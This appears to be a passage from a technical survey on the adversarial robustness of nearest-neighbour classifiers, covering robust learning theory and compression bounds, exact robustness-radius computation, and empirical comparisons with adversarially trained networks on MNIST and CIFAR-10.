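Limiting 1-NN to N prototypes makes its VC dimension finite in Euclidean space, although it is still at least N. In other metric spaces, the VC dimension can be arbitrarily large even with two prototypes. Any distances between 1 and 2 satisfy the triangle inequality, so we can construct a space with inputs x1, ..., xm, a negative prototype at distance 1.5 from all of them, and one positive prototype for each way of labelling them. Each positive prototype is at distance 1 from the inputs that should be positive and 2 from the rest, so we can produce any labelling by choosing the matching prototype, for any m. The compression bound still holds in such a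 space because it counts only the prototypes that can come from the training set.

### Robust learning by compression

Finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning, but the learner may have to be improper, meaning that it outputs a classifier from outside the class. Montasser and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails.

Their construction starts with 3m inputs whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Each classifier in the class predicts "positive" everywhere except at certain points, which lie within the adversary's reach of m of these inputs. No two classifiers share any of these exceptions. Suppose all labels are positive and the data consist of only 2m of the inputs. One classifier has all its exceptions near the other m inputs, so it is perfectly robust on this data. But a learner that has seen only m examples can't tell which of the remaining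 inputs belong to the data. However it picks a classifier from the class, there is some choice of data for which its robust risk is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Combining such constructions for every m gives one class that no proper learner can learn robustly, however large the sample.

An improper learner can easily avoid this difficulty by using the majority vote of any three classifiers. At most one classifier predicts "negative" at any point, so the vote is positive everywhere.

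The general method of Montasser and colleagues also uses a majority vote, and then proves that it works by compression. Let v be the VC dimension. The method is as follows:

1. Take every subset of the training set of a certain size proportional to v, and find a classifier in the class that withstands all perturbations of the examples in that subset.
2. Group together the perturbed inputs that all these classifiers treat alike. There may be infinitely many perturbed inputs, but there are only finitely many groups.
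3. Use boosting, which repeatedly adds a classifier that does well where the earlier ones did badly, until the majority is right on every group.
4. Keep only a few of the voters, chosen so that the majority is still right everywhere.

The vote then has zero robust loss on the training set, and the kept voters can be rebuilt from a number of examples proportional to v · v*, where v* is the dual VC dimension. This is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped, and it can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. The compression bound therefore implies that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, but the number of examples it requires can be exponential in v.

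Proper robust learning is possible if the classifiers' margin areas also form a class of finite VC dimension (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020, *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*). A classifier's margin area is the set of inputs from which an adversary can reach a different prediction. In the example with secret points, each classifier's margin area can be almost any selection of the inputs, so these areas have infinite VC dimension.

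### How small can a robust scheme be?

For ordinary loss, every class of finite VC dimension v has a compression scheme whose size doesn't depend on the sample size n. The best general upper bound on that size was exponential in v until Cai, Gupta and colleagues reduced it to order v² log² v examples, plus a small number of extra bits, in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026). They report that an AI system built on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the result autonomously. The conjecture that order v examples are always enough remains open.

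A compression bound for ordinary loss can carry over to robust loss. *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) shows that if a scheme of size f(v) exists for ordinary loss and each input has at most M allowed perturbations, there is a robust scheme of size proportional to f(v) · log M. If the ordinary scheme is stable, the log M factor disappears. Combining this reduction with the new limit gives a robust scheme of size on the order of v² log² v · log M.

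M is infinite if the adversary can move an input anywhere in a ball, but on a computer it is finite. If the adversary can change each of the 784 pixels in a digit image by up to 8 steps in either direction, M is at most 17^784. Its base-2 logarithm is about 3,200, so the factor is far from negligible.

Attias and colleagues also describe a class that is robustly learnable but has no robust compression scheme of bounded size. A scheme must achieve zero robust loss on every sample where some classifier in the class does, whereas a learner may fail on a small share of new examples. Compression can still be used to prove that a rule is robust.

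### Learning with tolerance

For a net with spacing γ to withstand perturbations smaller than r, the classes must be 2r + γ apart. On such a sample, another classifier could withstand perturbations of almost r + γ/2, so the net has fewer prototypes but a smaller robust radius. In the table, the net for r = 0.10 has a radius a third below the possible 0.15, and the net for r = 0.14 has a radius a fifteenth below it.

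Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner study the same kind of exchange for classes of finite VC dimension in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022). The adversary can move inputs by r, but the learner only has to do as well as the best classifier in the class would do against a radius of (1 + α)r. Their first algorithm outputs a smoothed version of a classifier from the class. It is simple, but it needs a number of examples of order

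(1 + 1/α)^(O(ddim)) · v/ε,

where ddim is the doubling dimension, ε is the permitted robust risk, and O(ddim) stands for at most a constant times ddim. Like the size of a net, this is exponential in the dimension. A second algorithm, based on compression, depends much less on the dimension and also works when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust.

*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) gives a stable robust scheme that needs no limit on the doubling dimension. It keeps v · log(eC/v) examples, where C is the number of balls of radius αr needed to cover the input space. In the unit square with r = 0.1 and α = 0.5, C is 100 under the maximum-coordinate norm. For straight-line classifiers, the scheme keeps about 14 examples, using natural logarithms, while the net for r = 0.10 may keep 100. The scheme can keep fewer because it only has to describe a straight line, whereas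 the net has to work for boundaries of any shape.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) gives simpler learners that need a number of examples roughly proportional to v. Even with tolerance, proper learning remains impossible for some classes of VC dimension 1.

### Bagging instead of compression

In 2026, two papers removed the exponential dependence on v without compression or tolerance. Both use bagging, which trains many classifiers on random parts of the training set and takes a majority vote. Each classifier is chosen from the class to make as few robust errors as possible on its part of the data. Adversarial training approximates this step in practice.

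In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) train one classifier on every subset of the training set. They prove that if the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, at most 60v training examples can fail when left out, where v is the VC dimension of the class. The robust risk, averaged over training sets of n examples, is therefore at most about 60v/n. For straight lines in the plane and 100,000 examples, this bound is 0.18%.

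The proof of the limit starts with q examples that fail when left out and, for each, a perturbation that the vote gets wrong. A counting argument shows that at least a sixteenth of all subsets produce classifiers that are wrong on at least q/5 of these perturbations. A classifier is never wrong on a perturbation of an example it was trained on, so each of these subsets must omit every example whose perturbation its classifier gets wrong. For any given pattern of at least q/5 errors, at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets omit the required examples. A class of VC dimension v produces at most (eq/v)^v patterns when q is at least v. If q exceeded 60v, the subsets for all these patterns together would make up less than a sixteenth of the total. This would contradict the counting argument, so q is at most 60v.

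In the corresponding argument for a net, the number of prototypes replaces 60v, so 1-NN can have a guarantee despite its infinite VC dimension, provided the net is small.

In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) reaches the same rate when a perfectly robust classifier exists, by training a number of classifiers proportional to v* + log(1/δ). Hanneke and Shaeiri also obtain the best possible rate without that assumption. In both settings, robust learning needs the same order of examples as ordinary learning in the worst case, whatever perturbations are allowed, so tolerance isn't needed to keep the number of examples down.

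Training can still take a lot of computation. Montasser constructs problems on which any algorithm that trains fewer than v* classifiers in this way has a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it receives. For v = 10, v* can be 2,047, but it is much smaller for many natural classes, including linear classifiers.

These learners also need to know which perturbations to withstand. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) studies learning without this knowledge. One option is to give the learner access to a perfect attack, which either finds a perturbation that fools a given classifier on a given example or confirms that none exists. According to Montasser, bagging reduces the number of calls to such an attack from exponential to polynomial in v and v*, multiplied by the Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many mistakes a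 learner must make when examples arrive one at a time. A net requires less information about the adversary. The learner must know the distance, but a single net protects its training points at every radius below (D − γ)/2.

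## How is the robustness of a nearest-neighbour rule computed?

For 1-NN with Euclidean distance, an algorithm can find the exact robustness radius of any input in polynomial time. With 60,000 stored images this takes a few seconds per input, and compression makes it faster. For larger k, exact calculation is usually too slow, and the available upper and lower bounds can be far apart.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

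A successful attack shows that the robustness radius is at most the size of the perturbation it found. A failed attack shows very little, because it may have searched in the wrong direction. Suppose a classifier has a positive prototype at (0, 0) and a negative one at (4, 0), and the input is (1, 2). The decision boundary is the vertical line through (2, 0), so a move of 1 to the right reaches it. An attack that moves the input towards the negative prototype reaches the boundary only after a distance of 1.20. With a budget of 1.1 this attack fails, although a perturbation of barely more than 1 succeeds. For the input (1, 20), the same attack must cover a distance of 6.7 to reach the boundary, although the shortest distance is still 1.

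Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, point out that Sitawarin and Wagner wrongly assumed that the smallest perturbation always lies on such a straight path. Weak attacks also make a classifier look more robust than it is on real data. Yang and colleagues tested three older attacks against 1-NN on pictures of T-shirts and shirts. The perturbations these attacks found averaged 0.080, 0.140 and 0.187 in the maximum-coordinate norm, while the smallest perturbations that would work averaged 0.029.

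### One quadratic programme per cell

Computing robustness exactly requires searching every region where the classifier gives a different label. 1-NN divides the input space into polyhedra called Voronoi cells, with only one cell per training point. A neural network with ReLU units also divides the space into polyhedra, but their number can grow exponentially with the network's depth, and finding its smallest adversarial perturbation is NP-hard.

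Let q be a training point with a different label from the prediction at x, and p one with the same label. A location x' is at least as close to q as to p if |x' − q|² ≤ |x' − p|². Expanding both sides, the term |x'|² cancels and leaves

2(p − q) · x' ≤ |p|² − |q|².

This is a linear constraint, so the locations that satisfy it form a half-space, bounded by the plane halfway between p and q. The cell of q is the intersection of such half-spaces, one for every other training point. To find the point of the cell nearest to x, we minimise |x' − x|² subject to these constraints. This is a convex quadratic programme, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and known algorithms solve it in polynomial time. The robustness radius is the smallest distance over all cells with a different label.

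Wang, Liu and colleagues keep only the constraints for points p that share the predicted label. The prediction changes if q is closer to x' than every point with that label, even if q isn't the nearest neighbour of x'.

With the two prototypes above, the only constraint on the perturbed point is that its first coordinate be at least 2. The nearest such point to (1, 2) is (2, 2), so the exact radius is 1, whereas the triangle inequality gives a lower bound of only (√13 − √5)/2, about 0.68.

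If we add a positive prototype at (4, 2), the location (2, 2) is closer to that prototype than to the negative one, so it keeps the positive label. The added prototype also requires the second coordinate to be at most 1. The nearest location that meets both constraints is the corner (2, 1), so the radius rises to √2, or about 1.41.

Because of such corners, one can't just measure the distance to each plane. In many dimensions, a cell can have enormously many corners and edges. Building the whole Voronoi diagram of n points in d dimensions takes time of order n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉, and for images of 784 pixels the exponent is 392. Solving a quadratic programme avoids this by finding the relevant constraints without listing the corners.

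The method also works for other measures of perturbation size. If the size is the largest change in any coordinate, the quadratic programme becomes a linear one. In the three-prototype example, the radius is then 1, because the adversary can change both coordinates by 1 at once.

Changing the distance that the classifier itself uses is a bigger problem. Under the maximum-coordinate distance, (1, 3) and (1, −3) are both equally far from (0, 0) and (4, 0), but (1, 0), halfway between them, is closer to (0, 0). The region at least as close to (4, 0) is therefore not convex. Voráček and Hein worked out the difficulty of the exact calculation for inputs whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1:

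| Distance used by the classifier | Perturbation measured by sum of coordinate changes | Euclidean perturbation | Perturbation measured by largest coordinate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of coordinate differences | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Euclidean | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Largest coordinate difference | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

### Bounds from both sides

With 60,000 digits in ten classes, about 54,000 cells have a different label from any given input. Solving a programme with thousands of constraints for each cell would take far too long, so Wang, Liu and colleagues use upper and lower bounds to skip nearly all of the cells.

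Any location that satisfies the constraints of some cell is a successful attack, which gives an upper bound on the radius. Lower bounds come from combining constraints. In the example with three prototypes, the adversary must move the input right by at least 1 and down by at least 1. Give these two requirements non-negative weights u and v. The weighted sum of the two movements is then at least u + v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is also at most √(u² + v²) times the length of the move. The length is therefore at least

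(u + v)/√(u² + v²).

Weights of 1 and 0 give a lower bound of 1, weights of 2 and 1 give 1.34, and equal weights give √2, the exact answer. The dual problem is to find the best weights, and the primal problem is to find the nearest location. The two problems have the same optimal value, but any choice of weights, optimal or not, gives a valid lower bound for the cell.

Putting all the weight on one constraint gives the distance from x to a single halfway plane, which has a simple formula. For each q, we take the largest of these distances over the points p, because the adversary has to cross all of the planes. The smallest result over all q is a lower bound on the robustness radius, and we can calculate it without solving a programme.

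The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort the training points with other labels by their distance from x.
2. For each one in turn, calculate a lower bound on the distance to its cell from a few halfway planes. Skip the cell if this bound exceeds the smallest successful perturbation found so far.
3. Otherwise solve the cell's programme, and update the smallest perturbation if the new one is smaller.

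On MNIST, the sorting cut the average number of programmes left to solve per input from 25.49 to 2.53, and the time per input from 36.7 to 8.3 seconds.

In each remaining programme, only about 50 of the roughly 7,600 constraints had a non-zero weight at the optimum. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore start with all weights at zero and repeatedly adjust the one that would give the fastest improvement. In a test on a tenth of the training data, this method was more than 60 times as fast as three standard solvers.

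They measured the following average Euclidean radii on 100 correctly classified test images from each of two datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format as the digits. The times are totals for all 100 images, and processing several images in parallel seems to have shortened them.

| Method | MNIST radius | Time | Fashion-MNIST radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from halfway planes | 1.370 | 102 s | 1.073 | 101 s |
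| Exact | 1.491 | 178 s | 1.128 | 131 s |
| Attack on the 10 nearest cells | 1.491 | 108 s | 1.128 | 66 s |
| Attack on the nearest cell | 1.530 | 44 s | 1.142 | 38 s |
| Straight-line attack | 1.851 | 145 s | 1.446 | 116 s |

Searching ten cells gave the same averages as the exact method to three decimals, but we know this only because the exact method ruled out the other cells.

Yang and colleagues also use an approximation that searches the cells of the 50 nearest training points with a different label. On their nine datasets, its average distances for 1-NN were at most about 4% above the exact ones. They describe the exact search as quick for 1-NN and use the approximation mainly for larger k.

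Voráček and Hein tightened the lower bounds by using the fact that pixel values can't leave the range from 0 to 1. Some perturbations that would cross a halfway plane don't produce a valid image, so the certified radius grows. For a classifier with 4,000 trained prototypes on MNIST, the average Euclidean radii were:

| Method | Average radius |
|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | 0.39 |
| Halfway planes | 1.86 |
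| Halfway planes and valid pixel values | 1.96 |
| Exact | 1.99 |

The triangle-inequality bound is much looser here than in the planar example. For a single pair of prototypes, the distance to the halfway plane exceeds the bound by a factor of (a + b)/s, where a and b are the distances from the input to the prototypes and s is the distance between them. The factor is 1.46 in the planar example and nearly 5 here, which suggests that these inputs are much farther from the relevant prototypes than those prototypes are from each other.

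### When more than one neighbour votes

For k-NN, the prediction depends on which k training points are nearest, so there can be a separate region for every set of k points. Each region has k(n − k) constraints, because every point in the set must be closer than every point outside it. With 1,000 training points, there are 1,000 regions for k = 1, about 166 million possible sets for k = 3 and about 8 trillion for k = 5. Many of these sets have no region, but in high dimensions too many regions can remain to search them all.

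Searching only the regions that contain training points is also not enough. Suppose the positive training points are at 0, 2, 11 and 12 on a line, and the negative ones are at 1 and 10. 3-NN predicts "negative" only between 5 and 6, where the three nearest points are 1, 2 and 10. The input 4.5 therefore has a robustness radius of 0.5. No training point lies between 5 and 6, and both negative points lie in regions that 3-NN labels positive. Yang and colleagues' approximate search, which examines only regions that contain training points, would therefore find no adversarial example for this input. On all nine of their datasets, it found closer adversarial examples for 3-NN than the older attacks did, but these distances are only upper bounds on the robustness radius.

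The algorithm in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin et al., 2021) searches outwards from the input instead. A higher-order Voronoi diagram divides space into regions within which all points have the same k nearest neighbours. Crossing a border normally replaces one of those neighbours. The algorithm starts in the input's region and repeatedly crosses the nearest border it hasn't crossed yet, until it enters a region with a different label. In the example, the first border is at 5, where the point at 10 replaces the one at 0 and the majority becomes negative.

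This search finds the smallest perturbation if it runs to the end. If it stops early, the distance to the next border is a lower bound on the size of that perturbation, because the algorithm has already searched everything closer. Sitawarin and colleagues add approximations for larger k, which found smaller perturbations than earlier attacks did on various datasets.

Wang, Liu and colleagues extend their lower bound to any odd k without listing the sets. 3-NN predicts "negative" only if at least two of the three neighbours are negative. At most one neighbour can then be positive, so each negative neighbour must be closer to the perturbed input than all positive points except at most one. The adversary can therefore leave one of that negative point's halfway planes uncrossed, which makes the second-largest distance to a plane a lower bound on the move required. At least two negative points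 must meet this condition, so the overall bound is the second-smallest of these. In the example, the bounds are 0 for the point at 1 and 0.5 for the point at 10, so the result is 0.5, which is exact.

For larger k, the same argument uses the j-th largest and j-th smallest values, with j = (k + 1)/2, and takes no more time. The bounds can be loose, however. On the digits 0 and 8 from MNIST, Wang, Liu and colleagues found these averages:

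| k | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 |

As k grows, the lower bound falls slightly and the upper bound rises by half, so it is unclear from these bounds whether a larger k makes this classifier more robust.

These methods also assume that the stored points stay fixed. If every point can move, including the input, perhaps through measurement error, the k nearest neighbours stay the same as long as each point moves by less than a quarter of the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th distances. Sumiya (2026), in *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures*, proves that a quarter is the best possible general guarantee. If only the input moves, the limit is half the gap.

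### Abstract interpretation

Another approach uses abstract interpretation, a software verification technique that proves properties of a program by running it on sets of values instead of single values. Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella (2024) apply it to k-NN. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) describes the general scheme for a different type of classifier. An abstract classifier takes a whole region of inputs and returns either a label or "unknown". It is sound if, whenever it returns a label, the real classifier gives that label to every input in the region. The share of test inputs that a sound abstract classifier certifies is a lower bound on the share that are robust.

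A simple version for k-NN calculates the smallest and largest possible distances from the perturbed input to each training point, then finds the k-th smallest of the largest distances. A training point whose smallest possible distance is greater than this value can never be among the k nearest. If all the remaining points have the same label, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. The calculation takes little compute for any k.

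It can underestimate the radius because it treats the distances as if they could vary independently. For the first two prototypes, take the input (1, 2) and a limit r on each coordinate change. The largest possible squared distance to (0, 0) is (1 + r)² + (2 + r)², and the smallest to (4, 0) is (3 − r)² + (2 − r)². The first stays below the second only while r is less than 0.5, although the true radius is 1. The first expression increases both coordinates of the input and the second decreases both, which can't happen at once. Tracking the difference between the two squared distances fixes this. The squared distance to (4, 0) minus the squared distance to (0, 0) is 16 − 8x₁, where x₁ is the first coordinate, and it stays positive for every r below 1.

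### Learned distances

If a learning algorithm chooses a single matrix M and measures squared distance as (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), the squared terms still cancel and the exact method still works. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* lets the matrix vary with the input, so the borders between cells can curve. Its certificate covers perturbations smaller than

(b − a)/(2κ),

where a and b are the learned distances to the nearest training point of the predicted class and of any other class. The constant κ limits how fast the learned distances can change. Part of it comes from the movement of the input, and part from the resulting change in the matrix.

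The second part makes the certificate very weak at the settings used in the experiments. It equals about 4,820ϱ²/τ, where ϱ is the radius of a ball that contains all the data and τ is the median squared distance from a training point to the nearest of several cluster centres. Two points in the ball are at most 2ϱ apart, so τ is at most 4ϱ² and κ is above 1,200. For features with a standard deviation of 1, even a difference of 1 between the learned distances certifies a radius of only about 0.0004. The classifier may be far more robust than this, since κ is based on the fastest possible change everywhere.

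Voráček and Hein avoid this problem for LPIPS, the Euclidean distance between the feature vectors that a fixed neural network computes from two images. Because the distance is Euclidean, the halfway-plane bounds apply in the feature space. Many points in that space don't correspond to any image. They exclude some of these points by requiring non-negative features and blocks of fixed length, which increases the certified radius. The guarantee is in terms of LPIPS and doesn't translate directly into a limit on pixel changes.

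### How compression helps

With m prototypes, the exact method solves fewer than m programmes, each with fewer than m constraints. Suppose 100,000 training points are split evenly between two classes. Without screening, the method needs 50,000 programmes with 50,000 constraints each, or 2.5 billion constraints in total. A net of 100 prototypes, also split evenly, needs 50 programmes with 50 constraints each, or 2,500 in total.

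In practice the saving is smaller, because screening already removes most of the programmes. Voráček and Hein's classifier with 4,000 prototypes needed an average of 1.77 programmes and 0.49 seconds per digit, compared with 2.53 programmes and 8.3 seconds for the full training set in Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment. The two groups used different software and probably different machines, so the comparison is rough.

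For larger k, compression can make an otherwise infeasible exact search possible. For k = 3, a set of 100 prototypes has 161,700 possible neighbour sets, with 291 constraints each, while 100,000 training points have about 170 trillion sets. However, the search then computes the radius of the compressed classifier, which can be less robust than the original.

Faster calculation also makes the robust compression bound easier to use, since the bound requires checking that every training example withstands the chosen perturbations. Calculating exact radii for 100,000 examples at 0.49 seconds each would take about 14 hours. Voráček and Hein calculated their lower bounds on the radii for all 10,000 MNIST test images in 33 seconds, so 100,000 would take under six minutes. Only the examples whose lower bound is below the chosen radius would then need an exact calculation.

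## How robust are nearest-neighbour rules on real data?

On handwritten digits, 1-NN withstands moderate perturbations. On colour photographs it gets most images wrong even without an attack, so robustness is of little use there. Networks trained against one kind of perturbation are usually more robust to that kind than 1-NN is, but may be less robust than 1-NN to other kinds. Measuring distances between a network's features instead of pixels makes nearest neighbours more accurate, but the adversary can then attack the network as well.

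### Two arguments about dimension

A digit image has 784 pixels, but digits vary in far fewer ways, and local intrinsic dimension measures how many. In m dimensions, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies the number of data points inside it by about 2^m, so we can estimate m from how fast the number of training points around an input grows with the radius. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) estimate the local intrinsic dimension of MNIST at about 13 in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*.

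Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, which became a workshop paper in 2017, that 1-NN is easier to fool when this dimension is high. Their adversary moves an input x straight towards its k-th nearest neighbour z until z becomes the nearest. For a large enough training set, it is sufficient to cover slightly more than a share

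1 − (2k)^(−2/m)

of the distance from x to z, provided this share is below one half. (Strictly, the theorem is about the expected number of training points at least as close as z, which falls to 1.) For k = 100, the share is 41% in 20 dimensions and 10% in 100.

This happens because distances become more alike as the dimension m grows. The number of points within a given distance grows like that distance to the power m, so the nearest neighbour is about k^(−1/m) times as far away as the k-th. For k = 100, the nearest neighbour is about 79% as far away as the k-th in 20 dimensions and 95% as far in 100. When z is almost as close as the nearest neighbour, a small perturbation is enough to make z the closer of the two.

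Amsaleg and colleagues tested the formula on a billion image descriptors, with k = 100. Only 22 of 10,000 inputs needed a larger share than the formula gives. On network features of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, the training sets were too small for the formula to hold, but the share still fell as the dimension rose. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) adds that the required share varies less from case to case in high dimensions.

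These experiments ignored labels and only measured how easily a distant neighbour becomes the nearest. The theorem also keeps k fixed while the training set grows, so z gets closer to x. A fixed k fits overlapping classes, where a point with another label is always among the first few neighbours. If the classes are separated, the nearest differently labelled point stays at least a fixed distance away, and more and more training points with the right label are closer to x than it is.

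In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) assume that each class lies on its own low-dimensional surface, that these surfaces are separated, that every label is certain, and that training points cover the surfaces densely. The Voronoi cells are then long and thin, and stretch away from the surface. For example, if training points lie 0.1 apart along a line in the plane, each cell is a strip 0.1 wide that extends until it meets the cells of the next class. An input pushed off the line stays in a cell with the right label until it is about halfway to the other class. Extra pixels only add more directions that lead off the surface, so they don't make 1-NN more fragile.

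They prove that if the classes are at least 2R apart and every location on a class's surface has a training point of that class within distance c, 1-NN is correct everywhere within R − c/2 of the data. This radius follows from the triangle-inequality certificate (b − a)/2, since b is at least 2R and a is at most c.

The number of training points needed still depends on the dimension of the surface. In one experiment, each class is a flat square of side 20, and 225 points per class are enough for c = 1. A ten-dimensional cube with the same side length would need a grid of about 10^15 points per class.

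The two results are therefore compatible. In both, a high intrinsic dimension makes 1-NN less robust, and the number of pixels doesn't matter in itself. They differ on whether a wrongly labelled point can be arbitrarily close to the input. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) draws a related distinction between attacks along the data surface and attacks that leave it. An attack along the surface that crosses the true class boundary would fool even a perfect classifier. Away from the surface, a classifier's boundary is only an extrapolation, and the geometric argument shows that 1-NN extrapolates well.

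### An attack on a different classifier

On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compared nearest neighbours with a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. At 0.5 per pixel, nearest neighbours classified 78% of the perturbed digits correctly, compared with 0% for the network.

However, nearest neighbours had resisted images that the attack built to fool the network, by repeatedly taking small steps that increased the network's error. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked nearest neighbours directly, by moving digits away from neighbours with the right label and towards those with other labels, the resulting images fooled nearest neighbours but not the network.

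The 78% can't be the astuteness of nearest neighbours at this radius. With a budget of 0.5 per pixel, an adversary can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image. A classifier gives that image one label, so no classifier's astuteness can exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%.

The direct attack did show one advantage of nearest neighbours. The images that they misclassified had begun to look like the predicted digit, so people might make some of these mistakes too.

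### 1-NN against adversarial training

Hagai and Weiss made the most extensive comparison, between 1-NN and TRADES, a form of adversarial training. They used 135 two-class tasks, such as telling dogs from frogs, which cover every pair of classes within each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. At each step, TRADES searches for a perturbation that changes the network's output on a training image. It then adjusts the network to label the original image correctly and to give both versions the same output.

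These are the average test results for the 45 CIFAR-10 pairs. TRADES training used changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and one version also used Euclidean perturbations. The last row is added for comparison.

| Method | No attack | 8/255 per pixel | Euclidean 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| TRADES, tuned for each task | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.2% | 58.5% | 14.1% |
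| TRADES, both perturbations | 94.4% | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary network training | 86.0% | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| Always the same answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Tuning involved up to 600 combinations of settings per task. A TRADES run on one task took about two hours, while building the search index for 1-NN took a third of a second. On the training images, 1-NN was perfectly robust to both kinds of perturbation, whereas tuned TRADES reached 74.6% and 29.3%.

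Hagai and Weiss conclude that 1-NN is more robust overall than tuned TRADES, because its accuracy averages 55.8% over the two attacks, compared with 50.6% for TRADES. But a constant classifier averages 50%, so the table is better evidence that TRADES fails under the Euclidean attack than that 1-NN is robust.

The paper describes the Euclidean perturbations as only slightly different from those used in training. Changing every pixel by up to 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean size of at most 1.74, but an adversary limited only by Euclidean size can also concentrate a change of that size on a few pixels. The standard CIFAR-10 benchmark for Euclidean perturbations uses a radius of 0.5, less than a third of 1.74.

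Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had already argued that training against one norm should leave a classifier weaker under another, because the best boundary depends on the norm. For example, if the two classes are concentric spheres with radii 1 and 3 in 100 dimensions, the best boundary against Euclidean perturbations is a sphere of radius 2, at distance 1 from both classes. The best boundary against perturbations measured in the maximum-coordinate norm comes within a Euclidean distance of 0.26 of the inner sphere, so a network that learned it perfectly would be easy to fool with a Euclidean attack.

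### A radius too large for digits

On the MNIST pairs, Hagai and Weiss report that 1-NN keeps an average accuracy of 85.4% under Euclidean perturbations of up to 8.4, while tuned TRADES keeps 0.7%. The 1-NN figure can't be right if pixels range from 0 to 1.

This result conflicts with another in the same paper. Every change of up to 0.3 per pixel has a Euclidean size of at most 8.4, so accuracy under the per-pixel attack should be at least as high as under a Euclidean attack of that size, but the paper reports 79.4% for the per-pixel attack.

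If 85% of digits had a robustness radius of at least 8.4, the average would be at least 7.1, which is also far above other measurements. A robustness radius can't exceed the distance to the nearest training point with another label, because the adversary can move the input there. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) report an exact average of 2.48 for 1-NN on the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 training images of each. Wang, Liu and colleagues found at most 2.49 for 0 and 8.

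These are only two of the 45 pairs, and others may be easier, but a calculation gives a limit for all 45 together, whatever the classifier. If two images with different labels both withstand perturbations of 8.4, they must be more than 16.8 apart. With equally common classes, an average accuracy of 85.4% would require at least 71% of differently labelled pairs of images to be this far apart. The average squared distance would then be at least 0.71 × 16.8², or about 200.

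Since no pixel is negative, the squared distance between two images is at most the sum of their squared lengths. MNIST pixels have a mean of about 0.131 and a standard deviation of about 0.308, so the squared length of a digit averages 784 × (0.131² + 0.308²), or about 88. The average squared distance is therefore at most about 176, so no classifier can average more than about 81% at this radius. The true limit is probably much lower, because the calculation ignores any overlap between the digits.

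A different pixel scale might explain part of the discrepancy. Dividing pixels by their standard deviation is a common preprocessing step, and a radius of 8.4 on that scale would be 2.6 on the original, close to the measured averages. But this wouldn't explain why the weaker attack did more damage. The 85.4% is therefore not good evidence about 1-NN, and if the radius is really 8.4, the 0.7% is weak evidence about TRADES.

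### Ten classes instead of two

Two-class tasks make 1-NN look more accurate than it is on the full ten-class problem. Ten-class 1-NN classifies a dog image correctly only if its nearest neighbour in the training set is a dog, so the image must be classified correctly in all nine two-class tasks that include dogs. Average accuracy on the two-class tasks is 75.1%, so few images are classified correctly in all nine. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, ten-class 1-NN classifies only about 35% of test images correctly.

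The accuracy of 1-NN on pixels under attack can't be higher than that. Hagai and Weiss cite adversarially trained networks from 2022 and 2023 that kept more than 60% accuracy on the ten-class problem under changes of 8/255 per pixel, and more than 70% with additional training data. 1-NN on pixels is at best half as accurate under attack as these networks, and later networks may have done better.

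Hagai and Weiss also compared 1-NN with 69 published networks, all the CIFAR-10 models then on the RobustBench leaderboard for changes of 8/255 per pixel. One of the leading models had trained on 50 million generated images as well as the real ones. 1-NN was more accurate than almost all of the networks under Euclidean attacks, and also under per-pixel attacks on the training images. 1-NN gets only about 35% right without an attack, so the networks it beat under Euclidean attacks must have scored below that. The networks' robustness was therefore narrow, but 1-NN is still not a usable classifier of photographs. Hagai and Weiss don't recommend using it as one, and suggest looking for neighbours in a better feature space.

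### Neighbours in a network's feature space

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposes a classifier that passes an image through a trained network and, at each layer, finds the training images with the most similar features. The classifier then adds up these neighbours' votes across all layers. The neighbours also show how well the training data supports a prediction, which can help to detect unusual inputs.

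As with learned distances, we have to divide the triangle-inequality certificate, (b − a)/2, by the sensitivity L, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change to the pixels. Sitawarin and Wagner estimated L around MNIST test images at 26 for an ordinary network and 1.8 for an adversarially trained one.

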